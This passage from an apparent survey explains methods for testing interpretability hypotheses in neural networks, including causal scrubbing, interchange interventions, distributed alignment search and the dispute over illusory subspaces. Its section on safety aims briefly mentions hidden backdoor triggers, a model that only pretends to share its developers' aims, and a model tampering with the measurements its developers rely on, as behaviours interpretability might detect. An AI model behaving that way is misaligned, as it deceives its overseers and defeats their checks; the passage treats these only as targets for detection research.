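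In the original network, A, B and C all read the same input, so they could not receive different inputs. Redwood therefore unfolds the graph into a tree, with a separate copy of the input for every path to the output. In the tripling network, a reaches the output by two paths, so the tree contains two copies of a, and each can receive its own number. This amounts to path patching on every path at once. Unfolding the graph also makes the test slow, because the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

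Many circuit studies had tested whether a component matters by setting its activations to zero or to their average. Redwood objected that this instead tests whether the network would work without the component. A network may depend on the usual range of a component's activations even when they carry no relevant information. For example, if a neuron's activation is always either 1 or −1, its average might be 0, a value that later parts of the network do not normally receive. Replacing the activations with those from a random input keeps them in their usual range and removes only their connection with the current input.

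Redwood reported the result as a share of the network's performance:

share recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − normal loss)

A share of 100% means the replacements did not increase the loss on average. The baseline depends on the experiment and can be the loss when the correct answers are shuffled at random, which corresponds to knowing nothing about why the network answers as it does.

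### Balanced brackets and repeated names

Redwood first tried the method on a small three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. Earlier work had suggested that the network checks whether the string has as many opening as closing brackets, and whether each closing bracket has an earlier opening bracket to match. The string "())(" passes the first check but fails the second. According to the hypothesis, two attention heads output the result of the first check and a third head outputs the result of the second.

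| Hypothesis | Loss | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads compare the counts, a third checks the nesting | 0.52 | 88% |
| The first two heads also check that the string starts with an opening bracket | 0.30 | 93% |
| The same, with details of how the first two heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% |
| The same as the second row, with details for the third head | 0.68 | 84% |
| Details for all three heads | 1.22 | 72% |

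The second hypothesis scored higher than the first because it was more accurate. The scores then fell as the hypotheses became more detailed, since each added detail allows more replacements. The test of the last hypothesis combined up to 51 different inputs in a single run. The drop to 72% shows that some of the details were wrong or incomplete.

These shares can make the hypotheses look better than they are. The normal loss was 0.0003 and the loss with shuffled answers was 4.30. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of about 0.57. On Redwood's scale that program would recover 87%, more than the most detailed hypothesis did. The comparison is a little unfair, because the scrubbed network remained very confident and a confident mistake adds a lot to the loss. The scrubbed network still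 classified 82% of the strings correctly, compared with 74% for a program that always answered "unbalanced".

The second experiment tested a well-known account of how language models continue repeated text. If a passage mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", a model can predict "ley" by looking back to the first occurrence. In this account, a head in the first layer marks each token (a word or piece of a word) with the token before it. An induction head in the second layer then searches for an earlier token whose preceding token matches the current one, and copies that earlier token.

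Redwood's *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account in a two-layer model. An attention head uses a query (what it searches for), keys (what each position offers as a match) and values (what it copies). The researchers scrubbed the inputs to each separately and then all together. Results are given as percentages, where 0% is the loss when the induction heads ran on unrelated text (0.213) and 100% is the normal loss (0.160).

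| Hypothesis | Query | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Adds the last three tokens to the query and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treats three of those heads as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

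The standard account explained about a third of what the induction heads contribute. When the team described the experiment to some of the researchers who had first proposed that account, they guessed the result roughly correctly. The induction heads evidently used more information than that account includes, such as whether several tokens in a row match. Redwood preferred the last hypothesis to the one that recovered 91%, because it is more specific about what the first-layer heads do.

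Variengien also applied causal scrubbing to the circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John. The experiment scrubbed the attention heads outside the circuit but not the layers between attention layers, which the original study had not examined. Buck Shlegeris, one of the inventors of causal scrubbing, later called Redwood's results on this circuit "mediocre".

### What Redwood knew of the Stanford work

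Like the Stanford method, causal scrubbing treats an explanation as a graph, matches its nodes to parts of a network, and replaces states with states from other inputs. But Redwood's post does not cite the Stanford papers, and neither does the discussion of related work in an earlier draft, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues. That discussion covers circuit studies, a method for locating facts in GPT-2, and the Alignment Research Center's work on "heuristic explanations", meaning arguments about a network that later arguments may overturn. The acknowledgements say that the study of GPT-2 by Wang, Conmy and Variengien "strongly inspired" causal scrubbing.

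Readers immediately noticed the resemblance to the Stanford work. A member of the Redwood team later explained that they had been "quite familiar" with that work, considered their own method importantly different, and had forgotten to cite it. Causal scrubbing was therefore not strictly an independent discovery, but there is no sign that Redwood derived it from the theory of causal abstraction. The unfolded graph, the averaged loss and the rule that replacements must leave the explanation unchanged all fit a method that grew out of circuit studies, in which researchers usually asked whether removing a part does any harm.

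### Locally consistent abstractions

Erik Jenner's February 2023 research agenda started from computations in general. A computation has a state and a rule for producing the next state, and an abstraction discards some of the information in the state. The abstraction is consistent if it meets Beckers and Halpern's commuting condition, with a computation step in place of an intervention.

Jenner came to this condition from bisimulation, which computer scientists use to decide when two systems work in the same way. The agenda discusses the causality papers and the Stanford experiments as related work and describes the Stanford method as "very reminiscent" of causal scrubbing.

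Applied to a network, the condition has to hold at each node of the explanation. Let v be a node, f_v the rule by which the network computes it, and g_v the corresponding rule in the explanation. As before, τ translates low-level values into high-level ones. The explanation is a locally consistent abstraction if, at every node v,

τ(f_v(parents of v)) = g_v(τ(parents of v)).

The test checks only one step ahead, so small errors do not build up as they can in the Stanford test and causal scrubbing, which check the final output. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum to about sixteen digits, and the explanation is the same simulation to about seven. The motion is chaotic, so the two eventually give completely different positions. A test of the final output would reject the explanation, even though each step is almost exactly right.

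Because the test looks only one step ahead, it can also accept explanations that make wrong predictions about the output. If a network computes something twice and averages the two results, an explanation that mentions only one of the copies can be locally consistent, even though changing that copy alone would not have the predicted effect. The test also needs an explicit τ, which researchers would usually have to learn from data. Interchange interventions don't need one because they use the same inputs on both levels.

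### Where the tests disagree

Jenner and two co-authors compared the three approaches later in 2023. They expected the tests to give similar results in practice. For example, the Stanford group's small network for checking that two inputs are both true failed some interchanges, and it also does poorly under causal scrubbing. When both inputs are true, the scrubbed network gets the answer wrong three times out of four.

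But each test also accepts some explanations that another rejects. The tripling network shows how this can happen in both directions. Suppose x is a whole number from 0 to 9, and consider this explanation:

- a holds the number, and the output is three times a.

The explanation leaves out b. In the Stanford test, if the base is 1 and the source is 5, replacing a gives an output of 15, as the explanation predicts. The prediction holds for every pair, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%. In causal scrubbing, any part the explanation leaves out takes its state from a random input. With 1 as the reference and 7 as the random input, b is 14 and the output is 1 + 14 = 15 instead of 3. The network is right only when the random number equals the reference number, which happens one time in ten. Shuffling the correct answers would do just as well, so the explanation recovers none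 of the network's performance.

The two tests give different results because they treat the parts an explanation omits differently. The Stanford experiments intervened only at the locations the explanation named and let the rest of the network respond as usual, so b could pass along the new value. Redwood's test treats anything the explanation omits as irrelevant. Redwood's researchers could repair the explanation by merging b and the final addition into a single node of its graph. A version of the Stanford test that also replaced the states of unnamed parts would reject the original explanation, as Redwood's does.

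The result also depends on what the researchers measure. Causal scrubbing compares averages over the whole dataset, so errors on different inputs can cancel. The tripling network's outputs average 13.5, and after scrubbing they average 4.5 + 9, which is also 13.5. If the researchers had measured the raw output instead of how often it is correct, the explanation would have passed perfectly.

Here is a second explanation of the same network:

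- a holds the number, b holds twice the number, and the output is 5a − b.

This explanation gives the right answer for every input, since 5x − 2x = 3x, but it is wrong about the last step, because the network adds b instead of subtracting it. The Stanford test exposes the mistake. With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, replacing b should give 5 − 10 = −5 according to the explanation, but the network returns 1 + 10 = 11.

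Causal scrubbing gives this explanation a perfect score. According to the explanation, both a and b carry the exact number, so the only permitted replacements come from inputs with the same number, and they change nothing. The test uses the explanation only to decide which states are interchangeable, not to predict new outputs, so it cannot detect that the parts combine in a different way. In the extreme case, an explanation in which every part stores everything it receives permits no replacements and always passes. A Redwood researcher replied that this restriction is not essential to the method and that nobody had yet written up the extension.

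Jenner et al. suggested causal abstraction as a common framework for these tests, and Geiger et al. later presented such methods as special cases of it.

### Perfect accuracy without abstraction

The Stanford test compares only outputs, so an explanation can reach an IIA of 100% without being a full causal abstraction of the network. In the simplest case, the network's output never changes, and any explanation with the same constant output will pass, whatever its intermediate variables are.

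For example, suppose a network receives two digits, x₁ and x₂, and always answers "yes":

- u = x₁
- v = 10x₁ + x₂
- output = "yes"

The proposed explanation has two intermediate variables. P holds the first digit, Q adds the second digit to P, and the output is "yes". A researcher matches P with u and Q with v. This match looks fine on ordinary inputs. For example, when the digits are 1 and 2, v is 12, and one can work out from 12 that the sum is 3.

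Replacing u with its value for the digits 4 and 5 sets P to 4 and Q to 4 + 2 = 6 in the explanation. In the network, v stays at 12, because it takes the first digit directly from the input and does not depend on u. The network therefore has no link matching the one from P to Q. Full causal abstraction rules this explanation out, because it requires the intermediate variables to match after every intervention. But the explanation and the network both still output "yes", and the IIA is 100%.

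A constant output is an extreme case, but the same can happen with any invented mechanism that does not affect the final answer. This does not contradict the 2021 proof that success on every pair implies abstraction, because that proof is for a high-level model with one intermediate variable. Passing the test separately for P and for Q does not establish that P affects Q.

Replacing one state at a time can also miss mistakes that do concern the output. If several units in a network all perform the same check and the majority decides, changing one unit never changes the result. An explanation can therefore assign each unit a different, incorrect role and still pass. Causal scrubbing replaced several states at once from the start, and later versions of the Stanford test do too, which exposes such cases.

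### What safety researchers wanted from a test

Redwood's most immediate aim was to reject wrong explanations without relying on the judgement of an expert who knew the network well. It expected interpretability projects to grow, perhaps with a rush of work just before very powerful systems were deployed. Shlegeris later argued that this made the complicated procedure necessary, because only a test that makes all the replacements at once can give a single number for a whole explanation.

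Redwood also hoped to have programs search for explanations, or to train AI systems to write them. This makes weaknesses in the test much more serious, because a search program selects any explanation that scores well, while a linguist who proposes a tree for natural logic has reasons for it that are independent of the score. Redwood described several ways a poor explanation can score well. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which one a component detects. GPT-2's circuit for names includes heads that make the correct name less likely, so an explanation that omits them can make the rest of the circuit look more effective than it is. Redwood suggested letting an adversary add whatever details would change an explanation's score most, so that any important omission would show up.

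In a third use, no human had to understand the explanation. The Alignment Research Center wanted to detect when a network gives its usual answer for a different reason. For instance, a network that normally approves a payment because the signature is valid might approve another because of a hidden trigger. A program finds an explanation that holds on ordinary inputs, then checks whether it still holds on a new input. Redwood hoped a similar method could reveal a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

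A stricter test is not always better for this purpose, because the explanation has to fail on the payment with the trigger. If only a complete account of the network can pass the test, the explanation will include the trigger as well, and nothing will look unusual. The test also has to give a result for a single input, whereas Redwood's published scores are averages.

Redwood gave up interpretability research a few months after publishing the method, and Shlegeris says causal scrubbing was part of the reason. In a later review, he wrote that its main contribution was negative results, and he doubted that anyone would produce very faithful explanations of networks beyond toy examples. Another researcher replied that the test had worked reasonably well on many tiny models, including ones that do modular arithmetic. Shlegeris also regretted thinking he knew how to interpret the percentages.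 He now recommends judging methods that use a network's internals by how much they help with a practical task, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements its developers rely on.

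## Learning where a variable is encoded

The Stanford experiments and causal scrubbing both relied on a researcher to specify which part of the network encodes each variable. Searching through whole vectors easily misses a variable that shares its vector with other information. To get around this, the Stanford group first trained networks to encode a variable in a chosen place, and later adapted the same training procedure to find where an existing network already encodes one.

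### Training a network to adopt a structure

Geiger and colleagues introduced interchange intervention training in 2021, in the paper that also defined interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The researcher picks a high-level model and decides which neurons should hold each of its variables. A training step then has four parts:

1. Run the network on a source input and record the state of the chosen neurons.
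2. Run the network on a base input, with those neurons set to the recorded state.
3. Perform the matching interchange on the high-level model, and treat its output as the correct answer.
4. Adjust the network's weights so that its output moves towards that answer.

If the error falls to zero on every pair of inputs, a high-level model with one intermediate variable is a causal abstraction of the network.

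In the group's small network that checks whether two inputs are both true, one such step raised the two weights behind the failed swap from 0.45 and 0.5 to 0.5012 and 0.5512, and slightly changed the output weights and the threshold. The same swap now produces 1.08, which is above the threshold of 0.95, so the network correctly outputs "true".

The most dramatic results came from a visual task in which the network receives a grid of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determines which of the other three the network must identify. For example, a 5 selects the digit at the bottom left. The training set left out some digits in certain positions, such as a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, and the test relied on these missing combinations.

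| Training | Test accuracy | Test IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, plus making each digit readable by a probe | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Ordinary, plus images with digits copied between places | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchanges within the same place | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Interchanges between any two places | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| The same, plus making each digit readable by a probe | 96.0% | 96.6% |

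Interchanges between positions helped because they put the internal state for a 1 into the top-right position, where the training images never had a 1. But copying the images themselves worked nearly as well, so most of the gain in accuracy probably came from filling gaps in the data.

The results on MQNLI, the dataset of sentences with several quantifiers, show more clearly that a model can be accurate without having the intended structure. The researchers trained BERT to store the relation between the two sentences' verb phrases at the position of the first sentence's verb, in a layer they chose. When they chose the sixth layer or a later one, both accuracy and IIA came close to 100%. When they instead used recombined sentences as extra training data, BERT also answered almost perfectly, but its IIA was very low. It evidently solved the task without storing that relation where the researchers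 looked for it.

Gains were smaller when a network had to navigate a grid by following commands. Interchange training combined with probes raised accuracy on new combinations involving colour from 56% to 80%, but raised accuracy on new directions only from 0% to 15%. The method has since spread beyond language and vision. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses it to predict blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes.

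### Distributed alignment search

Interchange intervention training changes the network, so it cannot reveal how an existing network works. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the training objective but freezes the network. Its method, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains only the alignment between the causal variables and the network's representations.

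They also dropped the assumption that each variable has neurons of its own. In the 1980s Paul Smolensky and others had argued that networks store concepts as patterns across many neurons, so that one neuron can help to store several concepts. The 2023 paper illustrates this with another network that checks whether two inputs are both true:

- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂
- The answer is "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8.

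The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20°. The network is correct on all four inputs. For (1, 1), the hidden units are 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88. For (0, 1), they are −0.34 and 0.94.

Suppose we hypothesize that h₁ stores the first input and h₂ stores the second. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing the base's first input with the source's should give "true". But swapping in the source's h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network outputs "false". Two of the 32 possible interchanges fail like this.

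The failure comes from looking at the wrong coordinates. Turning the hidden layer back by 20° gives

- y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂
- y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂

and these equal x₁ and x₂. In the new coordinates, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Swapping y₁ gives (1, 1). Turning this back into hidden units gives 0.60 and 1.28, and the network answers "true". All 32 interchanges now succeed, although the network has not changed at all.

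For a vector h of any length, the interchange is

h_new = h_base + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh_base).

The columns of the matrix R are vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. Rᵀh gives the coordinates of h along those directions. The formula replaces the base's coordinates along them with the source's and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. In the example, R has the single column (0.94, 0.34), and the coordinates are 0 for the base and 1 for the source. So h_new is (−0.34, 0.94) + (0.94, 0.34), which is (0.60, 1.28) again. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as a form of activation patching in a transformed basis.

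In a real network nobody knows the right directions in advance. DAS starts from random ones and uses gradient descent to minimise

the sum, over pairs of base and source, of Loss(network's output with h_new, high-level model's output after the matching interchange).

Each high-level variable gets its own set of directions, at right angles to the sets for the other variables. The researcher still chooses the layer, the position in the input and the number of directions.

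Constructive abstraction requires a separate cluster of low-level variables for each high-level variable, but here both hidden units carry both inputs. Treating y₁ and y₂, rather than the neurons, as the low-level variables still satisfies the requirement. DAS gives up the idea that neurons are the natural units for dividing a network into clusters.

### Equality and entailment

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a task from psychology. A network receives two pairs of objects and must output "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "false" otherwise. The answer is "true" for A, A, B, B and for A, B, C, D, but "false" for A, B, C, C. The obvious algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match and then compares the two results.

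In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS found directions for the two intermediate results with an IIA of 100%. The best match using whole neurons reached 73%. In the second layer, DAS reached at most 57%, so the network had apparently combined the two results by then.

The researchers then returned to MoNLI, the dataset about "not", with a BERT model that solved it perfectly. They examined only the vector for the marker at the start of the input. In the ninth layer, DAS assigned 256 of the vector's 768 dimensions to the relation between the two changed words and another 256 to the presence of "not". The IIA was again 100%, compared with 51% for the nearest match that used whole neurons.

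The 2020 experiment on MoNLI had found a consistent subset of at most 98 examples, just under 4% of the dataset. If every interchange succeeds, the whole dataset is one consistent subset. One reason for the improvement may be that the marker carries both variables. Swapping its whole vector would then transfer both the relation and the "not" and give the source's answer, so moving only one of them requires a method that divides the vector.

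The comparison is not quite fair to the older method, though. The two experiments used differently trained BERT models, and the 2020 search did not fit any directions. The 2023 scores were measured on the same data used to train the rotation, so they do not show how well the directions would work on new pairs.

In a further test on MoNLI, the researchers trained a second rotation to split the directions for the relation into one part for each word's identity, and it reached an IIA of 98%. BERT therefore seems to store the two words at this location and may compare them only later. The hypothesis about the relation would pass its test even if BERT stored only the words, because swapping both words also swaps the relation between them. In the equality network, the corresponding test for the identity of the first object scored 51%, about the same as guessing, so that network had stored the equality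 itself.

The team also applied DAS to untrained networks, which had learned no algorithm. DAS could not raise the IIA above chance in small networks, but it could in networks with hidden layers far larger than their input. The main objection to learned variable alignments grew out of this ability to find structure in random weights.

### From natural logic to simple instructions

DAS needs a new run for each number of directions a variable might occupy. For a vector of 1,024 numbers, a full search would take 1,024 runs. *Interpretability at Scale* presents Boundless DAS, which replaces this choice with a boundary b that training can move. In simplified form, direction number i takes part in the swap with weight

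wᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^((i − b)/β)).

If b is 3 and β is 1, direction 1 has a weight of 0.88 and direction 5 has a weight of 0.12. Training gradually lowers β. At β = 0.1, the two weights are almost exactly 1 and 0, so every direction is effectively either included or excluded.

The faster method made it practical to study Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters that follows written instructions. The researchers told it to say yes only if an item's price fell within a given range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and otherwise to say no. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They tested four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly:

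| What the algorithm stores | Best IIA | IIA with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | About 50% |
| That, and whether the price is below the upper limit | 86% | About 50% |
| The midpoint of the range | 70% | About 60% |
| The range itself | 72% | About 60% |

For example, suppose the base has a range of 2 to 7 dollars and a price of 1 dollar, and the source has a range of 3 to 8 dollars and a price of 9 dollars. The answer to both is "no". But the source's price is above its lower limit, and the base's price is below its upper limit. The second algorithm therefore predicts that moving the result of the lower-limit check from the source into the base will change Alpaca's answer to "yes".

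The two algorithms that check limits clearly fit better than the other two. The first is a less complete version of the second, so the two are compatible. Each variable needed about 5 to 10% of the available dimensions.

The directions also worked in conditions they had not been trained on. Directions learned with a range of 5.49 to 8.49 dollars had an IIA of 95% with a range of 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. The IIA fell slightly, to 83%, when the team put irrelevant text before the instruction or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". These tests matter because Boundless DAS also reached an IIA of 69% on a model with random weights, close to the 66% from always giving the most common answer. The IIA for that model fell to zero in every transfer test.

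The researchers took the rule stated in the instruction and wrote down four ways to apply it, so their hypotheses no longer came from linguistics. This makes it much easier to find hypotheses about a general-purpose model, which the team needed to do because its stated reason for wanting such explanations was AI safety. But it also favours tasks so simple that a person can list the plausible algorithms in a few minutes. The price task has nothing as intricate as the sentences with several interacting quantifiers that natural logic had made predictions about.

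### Comparing methods on the same tasks

By 2025 researchers had enough ways of dividing up a vector to justify a common test. In the causal-variable track of *MIB*, they submit a location in a language model and a set of features there that supposedly encode a given variable. The benchmark measures the effect of replacing those features with their values from another input. One variable is the carry in two-digit addition. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, the interchange changes the carry from 1 to 0, so the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

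For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that a model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter printed there. The benchmark shuffles the letters so that changing the position variable and changing the letter variable should give different outputs. Copying the position from the source to the base should produce the letter the base has in that position, while copying the letter should produce the source's letter.

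The benchmark's creators compared DAS with methods that select from ready-made features. These features were single neurons, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or the features of a sparse autoencoder, which describes each vector as a combination of a few items from a long learned list. These are results for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, as an average over layers with the best layer in brackets:

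| Method | Answer, science questions | Position of the answer, science questions | Carry, addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88% (99%) | 74% (84%) | 54% (65%) |
| Selected neurons | 85% (100%) | 69% (82%) | 47% (58%) |
| Selected principal components | 84% (100%) | 72% (83%) | 37% (56%) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 74% (94%) | 55% (67%) | 38% (55%) |

DAS did best overall, although selected neurons came close at the best layers. Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for finding interpretable features, but on this benchmark their features were no better than plain neurons. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that only one team tried to improve on these scores in the causal-variable track. It made significant gains with low-dimensional and non-linear features.

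No method in the table found a clean carry in Llama, perhaps because the model doesn't compute a single carry when it adds. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama represents sums with features that repeat at intervals of 2, 5, 10 and so on. A feature with a period of 10, for instance, has the same value for 4, 14 and 24. Separate groups of neurons compute the sum for each period.

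Feucht and colleagues used DAS to study how Llama answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier work had shown that language models arrange the months in a circle, which suggested that Llama answers by moving around it. Using eight directions per variable, DAS isolated the starting month and the number of months to add, with an IIA above 95% partway through layer 18. The results looked similar for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition, even though they trained the directions separately for each task.

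This suggested a shared mechanism, so the researchers swapped states between tasks. When they moved the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February", the month corresponding to 14. The reverse swap tended to produce 14 or, oddly, 114. Llama therefore adds first, then converts the sum to a month. When it got a question about months wrong, the swap into addition still recovered the correct sum 63% of the time, so many of its mistakes came from the conversion.

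DAS is slow when nobody knows which layer to search. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) shortens the search by comparing effects first. It records how an interchange on each high-level variable changes the output across many pairs of inputs, and does the same for each candidate location in the network. If changing the carry turns 42 into 32, a good candidate is a location where an interchange on the same pair moves probability from 42 to 32. *PLOT* matches all the variables and locations at once using optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. Researchers can then use the matched locations directly or run DAS only there.

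On the multiple-choice task, with Google's Gemma-2-2B, the options compared as follows:

| Method | Average IIA | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| DAS at every layer | 89.6% | 510 minutes |
| PLOT to choose the layer, then DAS | 87.5% | 25 minutes |
| PLOT alone, with principal components | 86.1% | 68 minutes |
| Selected principal components, without PLOT | 85.7% | 15 minutes |

PLOT made DAS about twenty times faster with little loss of accuracy. On its own, it was slower than selecting principal components and barely more accurate.

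On the task with two pairs of objects, Chang and colleagues also reached an IIA of 99.3% using single neurons and no rotation. This took four seconds, compared with three minutes for DAS. Interventions on whole neurons had reached only 73% in 2023, but PLOT's interventions are more flexible than a plain swap because it can adjust how strongly it changes each neuron.

### Finding the inputs that an explanation covers

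An IIA of 78% could mean that an explanation is slightly wrong about every input or exactly right about most of them. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) address this ambiguity in *Bucketing the Good Apples* by returning to the consistent subsets of 2020. They draw the same graph of successful interchanges, citing the 2020 paper for the idea. The 2020 paper required every pair in a subset to succeed, but they require only 98% of pairs to, so that a few failures don't break up a large group. They then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, which the earlier work had not attempted.

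Their first example is a version of GPT-2 trained to judge whether "(A and B) or C" is true, where A, B and C are simple comparisons. They deliberately tested a poor hypothesis, that an early location holds the final answer, and its IIA was 78%.

Suppose the location really holds only C. If "A and B" is false for both the base and the source, the final answer equals C, and the interchange succeeds. If "A and B" is true for both, the answer is "true" whatever C is, and the interchange succeeds again. The interchange can fail only when the base and source differ on "A and B". If A, B and C are each true half the time, the IIA should be about 81%, close to the measured value.

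The graph split into two groups, with "A and B" always false in one and always true in the other. From this the researchers learned which variable their hypothesis lacked. They added it, repeated the procedure at an earlier location and found A in the same way. The result also ruled out a different algorithm that gives identical answers, "(A or C) and (B or C)". The method could previously only test hypotheses, but now it could also help repair one, at least on a task this small.

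The second example uses Gemma-2-2B on passages that list ten people and what each one did, followed by a question about one of them. The hypothesis is that the model finds the answer by its position in the list. Only 24% of pairs were consistent. The hypothesis worked well for the first three positions and the last one, but poorly for the six in between. A classifier using the model's internal features could pick out new inputs on which the IIA was 98%.

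In the third example, Llama had to recall facts about cities, and the researchers looked for directions that encode a city's language. The overall IIA was only 14%, but the graph contained dense groups of mostly English-speaking and mostly Spanish-speaking cities, with an IIA of about 98% inside each. Li and colleagues conclude that the directions separate a few major languages but do not encode language in general.

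Even that may be too generous, because swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should change nothing, so a location with no influence on the answer would produce much the same groups. The 2020 study required a subset to include an interchange that changes the output, but the new definition does not.

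## How freely a variable may be matched to a network

A successful interchange test is good evidence for an explanation only if a wrong explanation would probably have failed. In 2020 the Stanford researchers could match their variable to any one of 36 vectors in BERT. DAS searches infinitely many directions inside each vector for those that make the test succeed. Since 2023, critics have argued that this freedom lets false explanations pass too.

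### A normally dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

- h₁ = x
- h₂ = 0
- h₃ = x
- output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only h₃ passes the input on to the output. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could change the output but is dormant, because it is 0 for every input.

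Let the base be 1 and the source be 5, so that the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Swapping h₁ alone or h₂ alone leaves the output at 1. But suppose we swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, which is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The two states differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂, so the swap adds half of 4, or 2, to both h₁ and h₂. The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

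This works for every pair of inputs, so both directions have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. IIA therefore gives DAS no basis for selecting h₃ over the other direction, even though the other direction works only by combining a unit that has no effect on the output with one that is normally inactive.

The researchers then looked for the same effect in GPT-2, on sentences in which Mary and John go to a store, John gives something away, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. The variable was whether the correct name comes first or second. They trained DAS to find one direction for this variable in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, and another in the hidden part of a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task. That layer has 3,072 hidden activations but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions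 of its hidden state have no effect on anything later.

| What the researchers swapped | Drop in preference for the correct name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction, feed-forward layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction, residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
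| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A drop of more than 100% means that the model now scores the wrong name higher than the correct one on average. In the feed-forward layer, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, and swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer. Every part of the residual stream is connected to something later, so the researchers instead removed the part that three important attention heads do not read. All three swaps worked in the residual stream.

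Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common. If one component sends a signal to another through the residual stream, any feed-forward layer in between receives it, so some direction in the layer will vary with the signal. The layer also writes to the stream, so another direction in the layer can imitate the signal. DAS only has to combine the two. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers. They recommend running DAS on the residual stream, which every signal at that position must pass through, and checking the result by other means.

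### The reply and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They first apply the critics' check to h₃, the direction that everyone agrees is good. Removing the part of (0, 0, 1) that has no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this shortened direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ would fail the check too.

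The figure of 1.8 depends on using a direction shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues define a swap with a direction of length 1, and rescaling to that length makes the new state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output 5 again. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make matters worse, but here it removes the problem. However, the suspicious direction also passes the rescaled check, because only one direction in this hidden layer affects the output and both candidates reduce to it. So in this network the check cannot distinguish a good direction from a bad one, with or without rescaling.

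The reply's objections to the experiments are stronger. GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right, so Wu and colleagues read an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They add that preference is a misleading measure. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference drops by about 50% but its answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often carry the same signal and that three that each shift the preference by half would together change the answer.

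In another experiment, the critics used DAS to make a larger GPT-2 output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues point out that this tests only the uninteresting hypothesis that the location in the network holds the source input's answer. Wu and colleagues say researchers should train DAS on many examples and test it on different ones.

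The remaining disagreement is about how to describe the network. In the toy example, let v = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and u = (h₁ − h₂)/√2. The output is then √2·v − √2·u + h₃, which equals x − x + x for an input x. In this description, v carries the input to the output, and u normally cancels it. Swapping v from the source 5 into the base 1 gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. Wu and colleagues regard this as a fact about the network that a good method should find.

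Makelov and colleagues accept that the equations do not rule this description out. Swapping h₃ also creates a state that no input produces, (1, 0, 5), so an unnatural state is not enough reason to reject the description. They argue that it would be strange for so many layers to have learned exact cancellation, and that a direction found equally well in random weights is weak evidence of what the network learned in training. That seems persuasive for GPT-2's feed-forward layer, but it relies on a judgement about which explanations are plausible, which is not part of the definition of causal abstraction.

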